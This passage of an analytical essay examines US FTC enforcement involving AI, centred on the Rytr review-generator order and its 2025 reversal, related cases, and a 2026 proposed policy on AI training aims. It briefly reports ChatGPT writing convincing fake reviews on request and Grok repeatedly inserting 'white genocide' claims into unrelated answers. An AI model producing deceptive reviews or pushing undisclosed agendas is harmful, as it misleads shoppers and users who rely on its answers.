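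The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, asked the FTC to withdraw the order for similar reasons. Its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024) argued that a user could get the same fake review from Rytr's "Email" feature. Lekas, who signed the letter, asked ChatGPT for five fictional reviews of a blue jeans seller and got convincing details about fit, fading and delivery that the request had not mentioned.

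Consumer Reports ran almost the same experiment with ChatGPT, which produced ten fake five-star reviews of a restaurant in Washington on request. But it concluded that the balance of benefits and harm was different for ChatGPT, because a general chatbot has many more honest uses than a review generator and anticipating every abuse of it is more burdensome. This answers the trade group's question about how Rytr differed from ChatGPT. However, Consumer Reports still saw a "strong case" that ChatGPT's developers should take some measures against fake reviews, which is unlikely to reassure the companies that asked.

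Consumer Reports responded to the free speech argument by saying that companies have no constitutional right to deceive people. That principle applies to a person who posts a fake review, but Ferguson was concerned about a tool that other people use to write.

The order was much narrower than the dissenters' examples suggested. The FTC banned Rytr from selling any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as generating" customer reviews, but let it keep its other 42 uses. A word processor or email tool doesn't fit the quoted description unless its seller markets it for reviews.

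Of the eight public comments, four supported the case and four opposed it. In its replies of December 2024, the FTC (2024) told the critics that the case was "narrowly focused" on its facts. It stressed the minimal input, the unlimited output and the usage figures, and denied having concluded that every company offering to generate reviews was breaking the law. But it didn't say how much input or what limit on output would make such a service lawful, so a developer could not tell where the legal limit was.

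Holyoak's objection to the breadth of the ban is harder to dismiss. The order would have stopped Rytr from selling even a redesigned tool that asked customers about their experience and added no details of its own. The usage figures don't justify a ban that broad. They are a reason to stop one account from generating thousands of reviews, which Rytr could have done by limiting reviews per product. Consumer Reports thought Rytr should have had such a limit all along. The Consumer Federation of America and two other groups asked the FTC to ban the service and also make Rytr restrict bulk generation. The FTC replied that the ban was "appropriately broad" but didn't explain why restrictions alone would not have been enough.

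## Is the dividing line really deception versus unfairness?

The distinction between deception and unfairness does not explain how the Republican commissioners, Holyoak and Ferguson, cast their five votes. In Rytr, they rejected the unfairness count and also the first count, a deception theory in which the majority charged the company with supplying the means to deceive shoppers. They had earlier voted for unfairness counts against Ascend and FBA Machine over threats to customers.

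If the legal label doesn't explain the votes, something else must. DoNotPay and the business opportunity sellers misled people with their own statements, whereas any lie in a Rytr review would have come from the user who posted it. The dissenters also objected that the FTC had not shown any injury. Or the Republicans may simply have been less willing to regulate AI. The five votes aren't enough to show which explanation is right, because Rytr was the only case of its kind in the sweep. The FTC's reasons for cancelling the Rytr order and the commissioners' decisions about other products are better evidence.

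### Why the FTC cancelled the Rytr order

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review all its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Ferguson and Meador reopened the Rytr order as part of that review, under a provision that lets the FTC set aside an order when the public interest requires it. Rytr consented and gave up its right to formal notice and 30 days to reply. The company had settled the charges in 2024 without contesting them and had no reason to defend an order that restricted it.

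On the first count, the FTC said it could hold a supplier liable for giving others the means to deceive if the supplier provided deceptive marketing material, sold something inherently deceptive, or knew or had reason to know that a customer would use the product to break the law. It found that the complaint described none of these situations. "Reason to know" is a looser standard than the actual knowledge that Ferguson's dissent ultimately required. A future FTC could therefore accept everything in the 2025 order and still sue a review generator, if it could show that people had posted the fake reviews and that the company had reason to know they would.

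The FTC concluded that the unfairness count failed because the complaint contained too few facts to show that injury was likely or that it outweighed the tool's benefits. The FTC did not discuss whether shoppers could have avoided the injury, the part of the test where the old majority had the better argument.

The FTC also wrote that the complaint acknowledged legitimate uses, "including creating an editable first draft of a review", and cited paragraph 7. But from that paragraph it quoted only that the tool could produce "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort", and from paragraph 6 only that the service lets users generate text for reviews. These phrases describe what the tool does, and someone posting fakes would value speed and a genuine tone at least as much as an honest customer would. In paragraph 14, the majority had flatly denied that the service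 had more than trivial legitimate use. The FTC fairly objected that the majority had no evidence for this, but the lack of evidence doesn't mean the complaint acknowledged legitimate uses.

The FTC gave no evidence that the order had held back Rytr or any other developer. It reasoned that an order not based on a legal violation can't help consumers and must therefore burden innovation unduly. The FTC reconsidered the order because of the administration's AI policy, but Holyoak and Ferguson had made largely the same legal objections in September 2024, before that administration took office. When the FTC announced the decision, Mufarrige, its consumer protection chief, said the agency was "targeting fraud and tangible consumer harm".

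### A novel unfairness charge that Republicans supported

In July 2024, two months before the sweep, the commissioners voted 5-0 to sue NGL Labs, according to Hunton's *FTC Issues Ban on Offering Anonymous Messaging App to Children* (2024). NGL ran an anonymous messaging app marketed to teenagers. The FTC alleged that the company sent users fake messages, such as "are you straight?" and "I know what you did", and then sold them a subscription that would supposedly reveal who had written to them. Appel (2024) reported that NGL also falsely claimed that AI filtered out bullying. The settlement required NGL to pay $5 million and banned it from offering the app to anyone under 18.

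Most of the charges were conventional, but one was that NGL had unfairly marketed anonymous messaging to children and teenagers while knowing that such apps harm them. In a statement that Holyoak joined, Ferguson called this "a novel theory" and supported it on the facts, but added that Section 5 does not forbid all marketing of anonymous messaging to teenagers. Holyoak made the same reservation, giving the example of an app that lets teenagers ask anonymously where to get mental health treatment.

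Two months before their Rytr dissents, both Republicans had accepted a new kind of unfairness charge against a technology with good and bad uses, and a ban on offering the product to a whole age group. They could accept both because NGL itself had written the fake messages and made money from them, which would have supported a case even without the broad theory about anonymous apps. The Rytr complaint rested entirely on a broad theory, since the FTC accused the company only of offering the tool.

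Two days after the sweep, Ferguson (2024) compared the two cases in *Staying in Our Lane*, a speech to consumer protection officials. He warned against stretching the law to regulate AI or solve wider social problems. But he did not think the Rytr case fell outside the agency's field, because false advertising hurts people "in their capacity as consumers". He objected, as in his dissent, that possible misuse does not make a tool unlawful.

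### How a spying app differs from a review generator

NGL did the harmful things itself, so that case can't show whether Ferguson would ever hold a company responsible for what its customers do. An older case against SpyFone is more relevant. SpyFone sold apps that let buyers secretly monitor another person's phone, including their photos, text messages and location. In 2021 the FTC charged the company and its owner, Scott Zuckerman, with selling the apps without taking reasonable steps to ensure that buyers used them lawfully. It also charged them with misrepresenting their data security and response to a breach. The commissioners voted 4-0 to approve a settlement that banned Zuckerman from the surveillance business.

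Neither Ferguson nor Meador was at the FTC then, but they ruled on the order after Zuckerman asked the agency in June 2025 to cancel or relax it. He argued partly that the FTC's priorities had changed. The FTC refused on 5 December 2025, 17 days before it cancelled the Rytr order. Ferguson and Meador found that Zuckerman had failed to comply in three of the previous four years and had not shown that his compliance costs, which he put at more than $100,000 a year, were excessive.

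This is only modest evidence that Ferguson and Meador agreed with the original charge. Zuckerman had to prove that circumstances had changed, and his main complaint was about security audits, not the ban. In the Rytr case, the FTC acted on its own initiative and asked whether the complaint had ever described a violation. Still, if Ferguson and Meador thought a supplier could never be held responsible for its customers' conduct, they had an obvious chance to say so. They wrote instead that keeping the order was in the public interest.

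The products also differ in ways that would justify treating them differently. SpyFone's app invaded someone's privacy as soon as it worked as designed. A Rytr review could hurt a shopper only if a user posted it, it was false and the shopper relied on it. SpyFone also took part in the concealment by disguising its app on the victim's phone as "System Service". It stored what the app collected, and in August 2018 an intruder obtained data about some 2,200 people. Some buyers may have had lawful reasons to monitor a phone, such as concern for a young child, but that would not make the app comparable to Ferguson's pencils and typewriters.

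### Agreement about fake reviews

The commissioners agreed that fake reviews are harmful. In 2024 they voted 5-0 for a rule against them, with penalties of up to $51,744 per violation, according to the news site techyes. Khan said at the time that fake reviews waste people's money and "divert business away from honest competitors". The majority later alleged almost exactly this injury against Rytr.

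The rule applies to businesses that write, buy or sell fake reviews. So Holyoak and Ferguson were willing to punish the people who deceive shoppers, but objected to punishing a company that supplied a writing tool those people might use. Swindle made much the same objection in the Shell Oil case, before generative AI existed.

These votes best fit the view that the Republicans wanted the company itself to have done something wrong, such as making a false claim, making a threat, faking a message or perhaps selling to someone it had reason to think would break the law. Injury is a less complete explanation, because they backed the DoNotPay case without proof that the service had harmed anyone, but it mattered a great deal in the unfairness cases, where the statute requires it. Their caution about AI probably made them less inclined to give the Rytr complaint the benefit of the doubt, but they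 still supported other cases against AI companies.

### Deception cases after the sweep

The FTC kept bringing AI-washing cases under Ferguson. In March 2025 it sued Click Profit, which sold online stores much as Ascend had. The FTC alleged that Click Profit falsely claimed to use advanced AI and to have exclusive partnerships with suppliers such as Nike and Disney. The settlement banned the operators from selling business opportunities and imposed judgments of $13.6 million and $7.3 million, partly suspended because they couldn't pay. The commissioners approved it 3-0.

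Workado is a closer match for DoNotPay. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts that Workado exaggerated the accuracy of its tool for detecting AI-written text. The FTC ordered the company to stop making claims it could not support. In August 2025 the agency also sued Air AI, which sold a conversational AI product, over its claims about how much buyers could earn.

These votes can't show that the two parties still agree, because no Democrat voted on Click Profit or the Rytr reversal. Khan left the FTC in early 2025, and President Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Slaughter and Bedoya, that March. Holyoak has since left too. Ferguson and Meador were the commissioners who testified at the April 2026 oversight hearing, where Ferguson called the agency a "law enforcer" and "not a general economic regulator" (Kelley Drye, *FTC Oversight Hearing*, 2026). The Commission's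 votes that April and July were both 2-0.

Better evidence of agreement comes from outside the FTC. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier*, strongly criticized Ferguson's FTC but called the cases against Workado, DoNotPay, Air AI and similar companies "meaningful consumer protection work". Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, published by the think tank TechFreedom, likewise saw nothing unusual in applying deception law when a company makes a specific claim about its AI without evidence. Both comments opposed a much more ambitious use of the same law.

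### Can an AI system's training be deceptive?

On 1 July 2026 Ferguson and Meador proposed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). A December 2025 executive order had directed the agency to explain how Section 5 applies when state laws require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

The FTC argues that AI companies have told the public, explicitly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer they can. People rely on this, and the FTC cited a figure that over 90% of users don't check the answers. On this view, a company misleads its users if it secretly trains a system to pursue some other aim, such as correcting what its developers regard as "historical injustices" in the facts. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) explains that ordinary mistakes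 don't count as deception, because the company has not steered the system towards them. A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims clearly and prominently.

The FTC singled out Colorado's AI law, which the state rewrote in May 2026 and which takes effect in January 2027. The agency fears that developers will distort accurate outputs to avoid liability for results that differ between groups, such as applicants of different races. If developers did this without telling users, obeying state law would be no defence. The FTC also argued that Section 5 overrides state law where the two conflict.

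Much of this is ordinary deception law. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that the FTC may be able to act if a company advertises one thing and secretly builds another. It is less clear whether AI companies have made the promise that the FTC attributes to them. Sayyed pointed out that the FTC's policy calls for evidence, such as consumer surveys, when an implied claim isn't clear from the advertisement. Slogans like "Meet your thinking partner" are too vague to count as that promise. The figure about checking answers shows that people rely on AI, but not what they believe about its training. The FTC also conceded that AI systems usually pursue several objectives and that consumers often expect this.

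DoNotPay explained on its web pages what "robot lawyer" meant. The FTC has no comparable text for the whole industry, and Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF noted that the agency cited no survey or complaint data about what consumers expect. This seems inconsistent with the Rytr reversal, in which Ferguson and Meador faulted the old majority for making an assertion without "any empirical or even qualitative evidence". But a policy statement doesn't accuse a particular company, so the FTC could still gather evidence before suing one.

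Critics also objected that the proposal is one-sided. The FTC's examples of improper aims include "equity" and "left-wing ideology", while a footnote exempts certain safety refusals and cybersecurity limits. Sayyed argued that a user who meets an undisclosed refusal also doesn't get what they asked for, and that the FTC needs evidence that consumers expect one kind of steering and not the other. The three advocacy groups pointed to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which at one point kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. They said the FTC had taken no action over it.

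The FTC's contrast between reducing bias and being accurate is also doubtful. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center rejected the idea that addressing bias makes a system less accurate. If a hiring tool underrates qualified women, for example, correcting it improves both fairness and accuracy. The FTC's concern is more reasonable where a developer changes a correct prediction only to even out the results, but a company could make either kind of change in response to the same law.

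The free speech objection has united groups that often disagree. The libertarian Cato Institute and the digital rights groups both objected that the FTC was making itself an "arbiter of truth". Techdirt recalled that in 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced", because that would have meant judging the news itself. Sayyed was more cautious, noting that the Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment protects choices about how to train an AI model.

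The argument for overriding Colorado's law is the weakest part of the proposal. A company could obey the state law and tell its users what it had done, and the FTC accepts that adequate disclosure prevents deception. The advocacy groups added that the law mainly calls for documentation and notices to consumers, neither of which requires deception.

In 2024 Ferguson warned the FTC not to become a general AI regulator, but two years later he proposed applying Section 5 to companies' aims in training their models. According to PPC Land, the FTC cited the Rytr reversal in the proposal as a sign of its restraint. The FTC would still judge companies by their own statements, as it did with DoNotPay, but it would have to infer the most important one.

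Public comment closed on 31 July 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version. Even a final statement would not bind companies or courts. To enforce the theory, the FTC would have to bring a case and prove that a particular company's marketing had misled reasonable consumers about how it trained its system.
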